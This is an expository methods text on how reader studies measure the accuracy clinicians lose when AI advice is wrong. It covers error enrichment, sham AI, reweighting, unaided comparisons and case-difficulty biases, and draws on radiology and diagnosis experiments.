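A reader can classify a finding correctly and still choose the wrong next step, so the measured loss of accuracy also depends on which answer investigators score. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) scored both answers in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast imaging cases. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the correct answers.

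Each case came with a percentage presented as the AI's estimate of cancer risk. In one version, the estimate fell in the correct band (low, intermediate or high), and in the other it fell in a wrong one. The errors were deliberate, as in an earlier mammography experiment with fabricated BI-RADS suggestions. Each resident saw each case once, in one version, then gave a BI-RADS category and recommended annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy. The investigators treated BI-RADS 1 and 2 as equivalent, and did the same with 4 and 5.

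| Answer scored | Accuracy with correct estimate (150 readings) | Accuracy with wrong estimate (150 readings) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category | 72.7% | 62.0% | 10.7 points (−0.2 to 21.6) |
| Management | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 points (6.9 to 26.5) |

The effect on the residents' management decisions was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the effect on their BI-RADS categories was not (p = 0.060), so scoring only the category would have changed the finding. Most of the drop in management accuracy came from the ten early-stage residents, whose accuracy fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent, while that of the ten advanced residents fell from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. Nobody read the cases without AI, so these differences combine the gain from correct AI output with the loss from wrong output.

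Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also compared the BI-RADS category and the management decision within each reading. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct category, 19.4 percent of management decisions still followed the AI. Scoring the category alone would have missed all of these errors. The investigators write that the residents altered their management, but each resident answered only once per case, so the study could not show whether anyone changed their mind.

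They report the reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right management, in only 4.3 percent of readings. They conclude that residents often stayed independent when classifying findings but not when deciding what to do. But the 4.3 percent figure doesn't fit the study's counts. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the right category in 93 readings and the right management in 101. If 18 of the 93 (19.4 percent) had the wrong management, at most 75 readings had both answers right. That leaves at least 26 readings, or 17 percent of the 150, with the wrong category and the right management. The study therefore supports scoring management as well as diagnosis, but not the claim that mismatches were mainly right categories with wrong management.

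### Numerical estimates

Scoring answers as simply right or wrong works poorly when the answer is a number. Suppose a tumor measures 30 mm, a reader estimates 18 mm and the AI estimates 24 mm. The AI is wrong, but a reader who adopts its estimate cuts their error from 12 mm to 6 mm.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people recruited online. In one task, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, saw advice from a language model that ranged from far too low to far too high, and then answered again. Following the advice counted as a good decision if it improved on the participant's first estimate, even if the advice was wrong. The experiment also had multiple-choice logic questions, on which all wrong options counted as equally wrong.

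With this approach, the same advice can help one reader and harm another. Investigators therefore need each reader's own first estimate, which a sequential design provides. They can then calculate how far the reader moved toward the AI, known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A reader who changes a measurement from 18 to 21 mm after seeing the AI's estimate of 24 mm has moved half the distance to that estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. How often people appear to rely on the AI depends on the weight of advice used as the cutoff. Bo and colleagues found reliance in 79.7 percent of trials when they counted almost any movement toward the advice, 60.7 percent when they required more than half the distance, and 32.7 percent when they required nearly all of it.

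Investigators can measure the loss without such a cutoff, as the increase in average absolute error, which ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low. If they keep the direction, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In the jar task, the average absolute error rose slightly after advice, from 45.7 to 47.0 percent, even though average estimates appeared to improve greatly, from 20.2 percent too low to 5.6 percent too low.

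A smaller error does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose doctors treat only tumors of at least 25 mm. A reader who changes the estimate for a 30 mm tumor from 18 to 24 mm halves the error but would still leave the tumor untreated.

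## Putting AI errors into the case set

Once investigators have defined what counts as an AI error, they need cases on which the AI makes one. They can use a real model's errors at the rate they naturally occur, choose cases so that its real errors are more common than usual (error enrichment), or write wrong output themselves and present it as the AI's (sham AI).

| | Errors as they come | Error enrichment | Sham AI |
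|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real errors at the real rate | Real errors at a raised rate | Invented errors, usually at a raised rate |
| Number of errors | Usually few | Up to the number in the archive | As many as the design needs |
| Control over error type | None | Limited to errors the model makes | Full |
| Deception | None | Readers may assume a normal error rate | Readers take invented output for real |

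### Real errors

Including cases without selecting for AI errors is the most realistic option, but it rarely yields enough errors. The PulmoFoundation trial had 15 AI errors in 658 cases. At that rate, investigators who wanted 60 errors would need about 2,600 cases, and in a fully crossed design every reader would interpret each case twice.

For error enrichment, investigators run the model on a large archive and compare its output with the reference standard. They then give readers a smaller set of cases in which the model is often wrong. Alberdi and colleagues built their second set of mammograms this way. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer set of 60 mammograms that included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives.

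How investigators pick the errors can bias the result. If they choose the most striking ones, such as an obvious tumor that the AI missed, readers may resist the advice more than they normally would. Drawing at random from all the model's errors avoids this. Investigators should also draw at random from the cases the AI got right, because easy ones would leave readers little room to improve.

### Fabricated errors

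Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* that the images a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. Investigators who write the AI output themselves can avoid this problem by attaching right and wrong advice to the same case, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did with the two versions of their breast imaging cases.

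Investigators who fabricate AI results can also set the exact number and type of errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made 12 of 90 sham chest X-ray results wrong, with 8 false positives and 4 false negatives. Investigators can also plant errors in text. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians received a language model's suggestions on six written cases. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the suggestions on three of the six cases contained serious errors planted by the investigators.

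Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) used the same technique on AI agents instead of clinicians. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, they write that such control comes "at a cost in realism". Clinicians will probably dismiss an error that no real system would make, and the study will then understate the loss of accuracy. One remedy is to copy real failures. For example, the AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included a harmless widening at the start of an artery and an artery that splits and rejoins.

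Another remedy is to slightly alter the AI's real output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. Without telling the radiologists, the investigators moved 30 percent of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

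In such a study, the AI error rate may differ from the share of outputs that investigators altered. The model may have been wrong on some cases they left alone, and changing a recommendation that was already wrong can make it right. Investigators therefore still have to score the output readers saw against the reference standard.

### The Dratsch experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the model for the fabricated design. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, with a suggested category on screen. They believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was a simulation, including a heat map they could switch on and off.

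For the first ten mammograms, every suggestion was correct, which gave the system credibility. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the next 40, or 30 percent. The figures for experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Gap |
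|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Both columns of percentages describe readings with AI. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms shown with a correct suggestion to mammograms shown with a wrong one, and included no unaided readings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, says that experienced radiologists "saw their accuracy fall" from 82 to 45.5 percent. Readers could easily mistake this for a fall from the radiologists' unaided accuracy.

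Each gap combines the gain from correct suggestions, the loss from wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the two groups of mammograms. If the inexperienced readers would have been right on 50 percent of both groups without AI, the gain would be 29.7 points and the loss 30.2. At 70 percent, the gain would be 9.7 points and the loss 50.2. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no unaided comparison, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

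It is still good evidence that wrong suggestions changed answers, because difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points and the ratings also moved toward the wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers followed it significantly more than the other two groups. The inexperienced readers gave their own BI-RADS ratings a median score of two out of ten and the AI's accuracy nine out of ten, although 12 of its 50 suggestions had been wrong.

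The aneurysm study did compare readings with and without AI on the same cases, in a set of 20 with many false alarms. On the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it, a loss of 40 percentage points. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The task was different and the groups were small, but the result is a reason not to treat the 36.8-point gap among Dratsch's very experienced readers as a loss.

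### How the share of errors affects readers

Readers may stop trusting the AI if they often catch its errors, or stop checking its output if they never do. Matzen and colleagues tested this with 208 people recruited online, who looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 120 images. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T and was right on 50 to 95 percent of the images, depending on the group. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but received no feedback on their answers.

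Participants did better overall when the AI was more accurate. But when it boxed the wrong shape in an image with no T, they caught nearly all of the errors if the AI was right half the time, and significantly fewer if it was right 95 percent of the time. These errors were easy to catch, since participants only had to look inside the box.

When the AI missed a T, participants at every level of AI accuracy found fewer of these targets than people working without AI, who found about 74 percent of all targets. In the group whose AI was right half the time, participants who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67 percent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly.

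However, the effect of the error share was not robust. At 95 percent accuracy, each participant saw only two errors of each type. In a follow-up experiment, the AI was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and 9 of the 18 groups saw only one type of error. In those groups, people again tended to catch fewer false alarms and misses when the AI was more accurate, but the trend was not statistically significant.

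Other research is also divided. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarizes earlier studies in which people monitored reliable systems less carefully and detected more failures when reliability was lower. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants trusted the more reliable system more but rejected wrong advice equally often at both levels of reliability.

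People are less willing to use an AI when they can plainly see its errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. A clinician reading an enriched set may notice fewer errors, because nobody points them out.

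An error rate of 30 percent, as in the Dratsch experiment, may also be high enough to change whether the AI helps. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 percent of the time can leave people worse off than no aid. The threshold is not universal, since Matzen and colleagues found that even a very inaccurate AI could help. If clinicians are warier of an AI that is wrong on 30 percent of cases than of one wrong on 3 percent, an enriched study will understate how much accuracy they lose per error in practice.

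### The order of errors, and feedback

Readers who see the same errors can form different opinions of the AI depending on when the errors appear. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label supposedly from an image classifier. The labels were right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

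Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, and it mostly stayed low. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, although the system made no errors toward the end. Novices trusted the system whatever the order, probably because they couldn't recognize the errors. Clinicians are more like the participants who had studied entomology, at least when they can tell the AI is wrong. The experiment measured trust but not whether people followed wrong labels.

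These results suggest that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the Dratsch experiment made readers rely on the AI more. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also kept the first ten cases free of AI errors, so that a bad first impression would not interfere with the experiment. Their participants were students who classified images of tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Students who had no information about the AI's accuracy made more mistakes on the second five wrong recommendations than on the first five, so they seem to have relied on the AI more as they worked.

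An error-free start is defensible if the study is meant to represent clinicians who already trust a product. It is harder to justify if the product is new to them, since real users may see an error on the first day. In either case, investigators should randomize the order of the remaining cases separately for each reader. Otherwise, an early run of errors could affect every reader's trust, and investigators could mistake this effect of case order for a property of the AI. Recording each error's position also lets them check whether the loss of accuracy changes during the session.

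Feedback would have a similar effect, because it tells readers how often the AI is wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) describes how data-labeling companies often mix in items with known answers to give workers feedback. In a reader study, this could teach readers to distrust the AI to a degree that matches the study's raised error rate. Clinicians often learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, so withholding feedback until the end is usually more realistic. A study can also test feedback itself. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that an editorial on the Dratsch experiment recommended continuous feedback as a safeguard.

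### What investigators tell readers

In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 students classified 60 samples with an AI that was wrong on 10 of them. One group read beforehand that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The groups misclassified 13, 20 and 29 percent, respectively, of the samples that the AI got wrong. All three misclassified 5 to 7 percent of equally difficult samples that it got right.

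The first two statements mean the same thing, but only the group that read about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only on the second five wrong recommendations. The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent on average, which was closer to the true 17 percent than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still followed its errors most often.

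The strength of a warning also matters. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), people without medical training searched mammograms for masses. Telling them that prompts could cause them to miss a cancer made little difference. A stronger warning and an explicit instruction to ignore the prompts reduced both missed masses and false alarms when the prompts were wrong, and correct prompts still helped.

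When investigators raise the error rate, telling readers the AI's accuracy in practice gives them a false figure for the study's cases, but telling them its accuracy in the study may make them more careful than they would be at work. The statement Matzen and colleagues used, that the output may not always be accurate, is true in both settings. Investigators should report the full wording they use, since it can change the accuracy loss they measure.

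Sham AI also requires deceiving readers about where the output came from. The cases come from archives, so no patient is at risk during the study, but the readers go back to treating patients afterwards. After Vicente and Matute switched off the AI, the uninformed students still misclassified 19 percent of samples of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 3 percent of other equally difficult samples.

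That is a practical reason to debrief readers, in addition to the duty to be honest with them. The consent form can state that investigators will withhold some details until the end. Once every reader has finished, so that they can't tip each other off, investigators should tell them that the output was fabricated and show them which suggestions were wrong. Enriched studies have a milder version of the problem, and investigators should also tell those readers afterwards that the AI's errors were more common than in practice.

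### Reweighting to the error rate in practice

The raw average from an enriched study is a poor estimate of the AI's effect in practice. In the earlier example, where good advice added 5 points and bad advice subtracted 30, average accuracy rose by 3.25 points at an error rate of 5 percent. If 5 percent is the rate in practice but the AI is wrong on 30 percent of the study's cases, average accuracy in the study would fall by 5.5 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 30 = −5.5).

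Replacing the study's error rate with the real one is called reweighting. It is valid because investigators calculate the gain only from AI-correct cases and the loss only from AI-incorrect ones, so the number of cases in each group affects only the precision of the two estimates. Investigators can get the same result by weighting each case by its group's share in practice divided by that group's share in the study. Here each AI-incorrect case would count as one-sixth of a case (5 ÷ 30), and each AI-correct case as about 1.36 cases (95 ÷ 70).

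Investigators have to get the real error rate from another source, ideally a large study of routine use, such as the lung-clot study by Mansuri and colleagues. They also need to match the mix of errors seen in practice. Suppose readers lose 30 points when the AI misses a cancer and 10 points when it marks healthy tissue. A study with equal numbers of both errors would find an average loss of 20 points. If nine in ten errors in practice are false marks, the average loss in practice would be 12 points.

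Reweighting assumes that clinicians would respond to each case the same way if errors were rarer. But frequent errors in a study might make them wary, so that they gain only 5 points from good advice and lose only 30 from bad advice, when in practice they would gain 8 and lose 45. At a 5 percent error rate, the reweighted estimate would be a rise of 3.25 points, while the true figure would be 5.35. The study would understate both the benefit of the AI and the harm from its errors.

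The FDA warns that extra disease in the case set may change how readily readers call a case abnormal, and reweighting can't undo that effect either. When disease is rare, people tend to answer "no disease" more often and miss more of it. Kunar and Watson found that their strong warning reduced both misses and false alarms when half the images contained a mass, but reduced only false alarms when a tenth did.

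Reweighting also cannot make a laboratory reading resemble a clinical one. Sánchez notes that the readings in the Dratsch experiment had no clinical consequences, and concludes that the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in routine screening. Readers might check the AI's advice less carefully when no patient depends on them, or more carefully because they know they are in a study.

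Investigators can at least randomly assign readers to case sets with different shares of AI errors and test whether the share affects how much accuracy they lose. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* proposes a similar method that measures how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI output.

With sham AI, investigators can also keep errors rare for each reader and still collect many of them. If 20 readers each interpret 100 cases and get wrong advice on five, and the five differ from reader to reader, the study yields 100 AI-incorrect readings while each reader experiences an error rate of 5 percent. A real model is wrong on the same cases for everyone, but investigators can achieve a similar result by giving different cases to different groups of readers, as in a split-plot design.

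## Separating the effect of wrong advice from case difficulty

A faint tumor or unusual symptoms can mislead both an AI and a clinician, so clinicians' low accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong is not necessarily caused by the AI. In the PulmoFoundation trial, most of the readings that matched the model's error had also been wrong without the model's help.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured this overlap in ten datasets of yes-or-no decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. They took cases on which the AI disagreed with a person working without it, and checked which of the two a second unaided person agreed with. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person gave the right answer only 47 percent of the time, and so made the same mistake as the AI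 more than half the time without having seen its answer.

Figures on how often readers follow wrong output are hard to interpret for this reason. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers followed the AI in 70 percent of cases where it missed an abnormality. But unaided readers missed about 46 percent of all abnormalities, and probably a larger share of those the AI missed. If they would have missed 60 percent of those on their own, the AI's output would account for only 10 of the 70 percentage points.

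### The differential-diagnosis-list trial

A small randomized trial in Japan shows how much case difficulty can contribute. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians written histories of 16 real patients. Half the physicians also saw an AI-generated list of up to ten possible diagnoses. Each physician had two minutes per patient to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one.

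The investigators chose eight patients for whom the AI's list included the right diagnosis and eight for whom it didn't. For example, the AI had recognized diabetes in a man with thirst and frequent urination but missed a heart attack in a man with a cough, diarrhea and a poor appetite.

| | Without the list | With the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list (88 readings per group) | 65 correct (73.9%) | 74 correct (84.1%) | Gain: 10.2 points |
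| Right diagnosis not on the list (88 readings per group) | 34 correct (38.6%) | 27 correct (30.7%) | Loss: 8.0 points |
| Gap between the two kinds of case | 35.2 points | 53.4 points | |

The top left cell of the table shows 65 correct answers, but the published text gives 64 (72.7 percent). 65 is the count that matches the paper's totals, because physicians without the list gave 99 correct answers in all, 34 of them on the other eight patients. Using 64 would make the gain 11.4 points and the unaided gap 34.1 points, but would not change the loss.

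Physicians who saw the AI's lists scored 53 points lower on patients whose list was wrong than on those whose list was right. Physicians who never saw a list also scored 35 points lower on the same patients, so wrong advice does not explain the whole drop. On the patients with wrong lists, the two groups differed by seven correct answers, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval, treating all readings as independent, runs from a 6-point benefit to a 22-point loss, so the trial is too small to rule out either no harm or a large loss.

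Harada and colleagues also report that having the right diagnosis on the AI's list had the greatest positive effect on accuracy (adjusted odds ratio 7.68). Half the readings behind that ratio came from physicians who were not shown the list. Among those physicians, the odds of a correct answer were still 4.5 times as high for patients whose list contained the right diagnosis. The ratio therefore largely reflects which patients were easy to diagnose, and it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that a more accurate AI is critical to making physicians more accurate.

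### Randomly assigned advice

In the Japanese trial, right and wrong lists belonged to different patients. When researchers fabricate the AI's output, they can randomize whether a reader sees right or wrong advice on a given case. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* summarizes a 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues, who showed 220 physicians eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. For each physician, the advice was wrong on two randomly chosen X-rays and right on the other six. Some physicians saw a box around the area the AI's suggestion was based on, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

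| Explanation shown | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 69.2 points |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% | 59.2 points |

Case difficulty can't explain these gaps, because the same eight X-rays appear in both columns. The advice made the difference.

As in the Dratsch experiment, however, the figures don't show how much of each gap is loss. Physicians looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, but they didn't record a diagnosis, and no group worked without AI. Across both kinds of explanation, physicians were right on 88.7 percent of readings with right advice and 24.9 percent with wrong advice, so the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice add up to 63.7 points. The loss would be about 50 points if physicians would have been right 75 percent of the time unaided, but only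 about 20 if they would have been right 45 percent of the time. The physicians also started from the AI's prefilled answer, which they could accept, change or reject. This made agreeing easier than disagreeing and may have widened the gap.

If another group of physicians had read the eight X-rays unaided, their accuracy would have supplied the missing number. The strongest design therefore assigns each reading at random to no advice, right advice or wrong advice. With 100 cases, each reader could interpret 50 unaided, 40 with right advice and 10 with wrong advice, so the AI would be wrong on 20 percent of the cases for which it gives advice. If the investigators rotate the cases among readers, every case appears in all three conditions and no reader sees a case twice.

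This design assumes that readers believe the fabricated output. It also assumes that the AI's performance on earlier cases doesn't strongly affect how they respond to later ones, including the cases they read unaided.

### Unaided readings of the same cases

A real AI usually gives the same output on a case every time, so investigators can't randomize whether it is right. They can still take the cases it gets wrong and compare readings made with and without its output. This comparison isolates the accuracy lost to wrong advice if nothing else differs between the two conditions, including the readers' skill, effort and time.

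Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each of 45 patients, a model estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which gave 135 predictions. The investigators focused on 28 predictions, about 90 percent of them wrong. On these, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent with it.

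Each clinician saw only nine patients, so aided and unaided decisions about any one patient came mostly from different people. The statistical analysis allowed for differences among patients, conditions and clinicians. The difference between the two percentages was statistically significant (p < 0.001), even though their confidence intervals overlap widely (47 to 75 percent and 36 to 65 percent). This is possible because much of the uncertainty about each percentage comes from factors that affect both, such as how hard the cases happened to be, and largely cancels out in the comparison.

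For another group, the experiment replaced those 28 predictions with a message that the AI was deferring to the clinician. These clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for clinicians without AI, even though they had acknowledged that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. Investigators therefore shouldn't hide the AI's output on some cases in an aided session and treat those readings as unaided.

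In a sequential design, each reader's first answer provides the unaided comparison. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed several experiments of this kind. In one, 223 participants with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgments each, five of them with wrong advice. On those five, accuracy fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent after participants saw the advice. Final accuracy was poor, but participants had made most of the errors before seeing the advice.

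In another experiment, 258 people did a trip-planning task, which had six versions that differed in complexity and kind of uncertainty. Accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9 to 72.1 percent across the versions, but the accuracy of people's first answers varied in much the same way, so this range doesn't show that wrong advice does far more harm on some tasks than on others. On average, accuracy fell only from 47.3 to 45.7 percent, and the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu adjusted for the first answers.

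Some AI systems respond to what the clinician does, so investigators don't automatically know whether the AI would have been right when the clinician worked unaided. To find out, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran the AI during both aided and unaided consultations but hid it from the physicians in the unaided ones. In their study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen family physicians in Spain interviewed simulated patients by voice while the AI listened and suggested diagnoses.

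When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent) with the suggestions visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent) with them hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and a large part of the agreement would probably have occurred even if the physicians had not seen the suggestions. The comparison is also imperfect because visible suggestions can change which questions a physician asks, and therefore the information the AI receives and what it suggests next.

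### When the unaided comparison is flawed or missing

Aided and unaided readers sometimes differ in more than whether they have AI. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, for example, the aided readers may have been more reluctant to recall patients. A difference of differences can remove this kind of shift by subtracting the change on AI-correct cases from the change on AI-incorrect ones. Aided readers did 25 points worse than unaided readers on unmarked cancers and 9 points worse on correctly marked ones, so the difference of differences is 16 points.

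This number measures how much worse readers do with wrong advice than with right advice, after allowing for difficulty. It is the gain from right advice plus the loss from wrong advice, here −9 plus 25, so it equals the loss only if right advice has no effect. In the Japanese trial it is 18.2 points, of which only 8.0 are loss.

A difference of differences assumes that any other influence, such as reluctance to recall patients, changes accuracy equally on AI-correct and AI-incorrect cases. That is doubtful if readers are right on nearly all the AI-correct cases and few of the AI-incorrect ones, because accuracy has less room to rise on the first group or fall on the second.

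Whether two changes in accuracy are equal also depends on the scale. A fall from 60 to 50 percent and one from 20 to 10 percent are both 10 points, but the odds of a correct answer fall by a third in the first and by more than half in the second. Investigators should choose between percentage points and odds before they see the results.

The weakest approach compares AI-incorrect cases with AI-correct ones that seem equally hard, without using unaided readings. This assumes that investigators have measured everything that makes a case hard. Harada and colleagues balanced their two sets of patients across four disease groups, such as heart and lung disease, yet unaided accuracy still differed by 35 points. Lesion size, image quality or experts' difficulty ratings may work better, but they can also miss whatever misled the AI.

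Statistical models don't remove the need for unaided readings. An analysis can estimate a separate difficulty for every case, but if every reading of a case came with the same wrong advice, it can't separate the case's difficulty from the effect of the advice. Even a small group of unaided readers provides some data for estimating the difficulty on its own.

### Order and memory

If readers always use the AI second, they also get a second look at every case. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists read cases without AI and then again with it 0 to 18 days later, six days on average. The share of cases with the right diagnosis among their top three rose from 75.4 to 78.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. A second look alone could produce a rise of that size.

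A fixed order distorts the gain and the loss in opposite directions. Suppose clinicians always read with AI second, and a second look alone raises accuracy by 3 points on all cases. If good advice adds 10 points and bad advice subtracts 8, the study would report a gain of 13 and a loss of 5. Randomizing which condition comes first solves this problem.

In a sequential design, the AI output has to come after the clinician's first answer, but investigators can ask for a second answer on some randomly chosen cases without showing the output. Changes between the two answers on those cases show the effect of the second look alone.

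The order can matter even when the cases are different. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues always treated their three unaided patients first. The study therefore understated the loss if they improved with practice, and overstated it if they grew tired or careless. Some clinicians also saw the same patient twice by mistake, first without AI and later with it. The investigators repeated the analysis without the second encounters, and leaving them out had no effect on the results.

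Memory effects are harder to cancel out than practice effects. A reader who remembers their unaided answer may repeat it in the aided session and so resist wrong advice more than usual. A reader who had the AI first may remember its wrong suggestion and repeat it in the unaided session. Both shrink the measured loss, so randomizing the order of the sessions doesn't remove this bias.

A longer washout helps, and so does analyzing the first session separately, when nobody has seen the cases before. That analysis compares different readers and is less precise, but if the accuracy loss were much larger in the first session than in the full study, it would suggest that remembering cases makes the measured harm smaller.

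### Regression to the mean

Investigators often want to know whether AI has a different effect on hard cases. Sorting cases by unaided accuracy and comparing aided and unaided results within each group can mislead them because of regression to the mean. Chance affects unaided accuracy, especially with few readings per case, so cases with unusually low accuracy the first time will tend to have higher accuracy the next time, with or without AI, and cases with unusually high accuracy will tend to have lower accuracy.

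In this invented example, all cases are equally hard, readers are right 65 percent of the time, and the AI has no effect. Three readers interpret each case unaided, and the investigators sort the cases by the result.

| Unaided result | Share of cases | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 3 correct | 28% | 28% | 65% | +37 points |
| 2 of 3 correct | 44% | 67% | 65% | −2 points |
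| 3 of 3 correct | 27% | 100% | 65% | −35 points |

In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, accuracy with the AI was 43.9 points higher on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower on the easiest quarter. They caution that they estimated difficulty from the same unaided answers that served as the baseline. They had about three unaided consultations per case, and physicians listed the right diagnosis in 65 percent of all unaided consultations. With so few answers per case, chance can make a case look harder or easier than it is, so the AI could appear to help on hard cases and hurt on easy ones even if it did neither. Part of the pattern may be real, but the analysis can't show how much.

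Sorting readers by skill creates the same problem. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and the effect of AI, radiologists with larger unaided errors seemed to benefit more, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of unaided error. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, the association was no longer statistically significant.

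For case difficulty, the equivalent solution is to divide the readers, so that investigators can use one group's unaided answers to sort the cases and another group's answers to measure the gain and the loss. The overall loss doesn't need this correction because the cases are sorted by whether the AI was right, which doesn't depend on chance in the readers' answers.

### Very hard cases

On very hard cases, as in the PulmoFoundation trial, the loss in accuracy can be small because readers get few of them right even without AI. This floor effect is a reason to report unaided accuracy alongside the loss.

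Investigators may want to exclude cases that the AI gets wrong and almost no unaided reader gets right. A separate group of readers should identify these cases, because selecting on the study's own unaided answers would bring back regression to the mean. The remaining cases will not represent all the AI's errors, so the accuracy loss on them will probably overstate the average loss in practice.

### Random errors and real errors

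Assigning wrong advice to cases at random gives the cleanest comparison, but it often puts errors on easy cases that a real AI would get right. Real errors are more common on hard cases, where readers are right less often on their own but may be more easily swayed when they are. The accuracy loss from random errors could therefore be larger or smaller than the loss from real ones.

In the Prinster experiment, physicians given right advice were correct on 95 percent of readings of an X-ray showing pneumonia and 54 percent of readings of one showing a rib fracture, so the fracture was probably harder to see. With wrong advice, they were correct on 53 percent of the pneumonia readings and 14 percent of the fracture readings. Accuracy differed by about 40 points between right and wrong advice on both X-rays. The wrong suggestions were different for the two X-rays, so difficulty may not be the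 only reason physicians given wrong advice did worse on the fracture.

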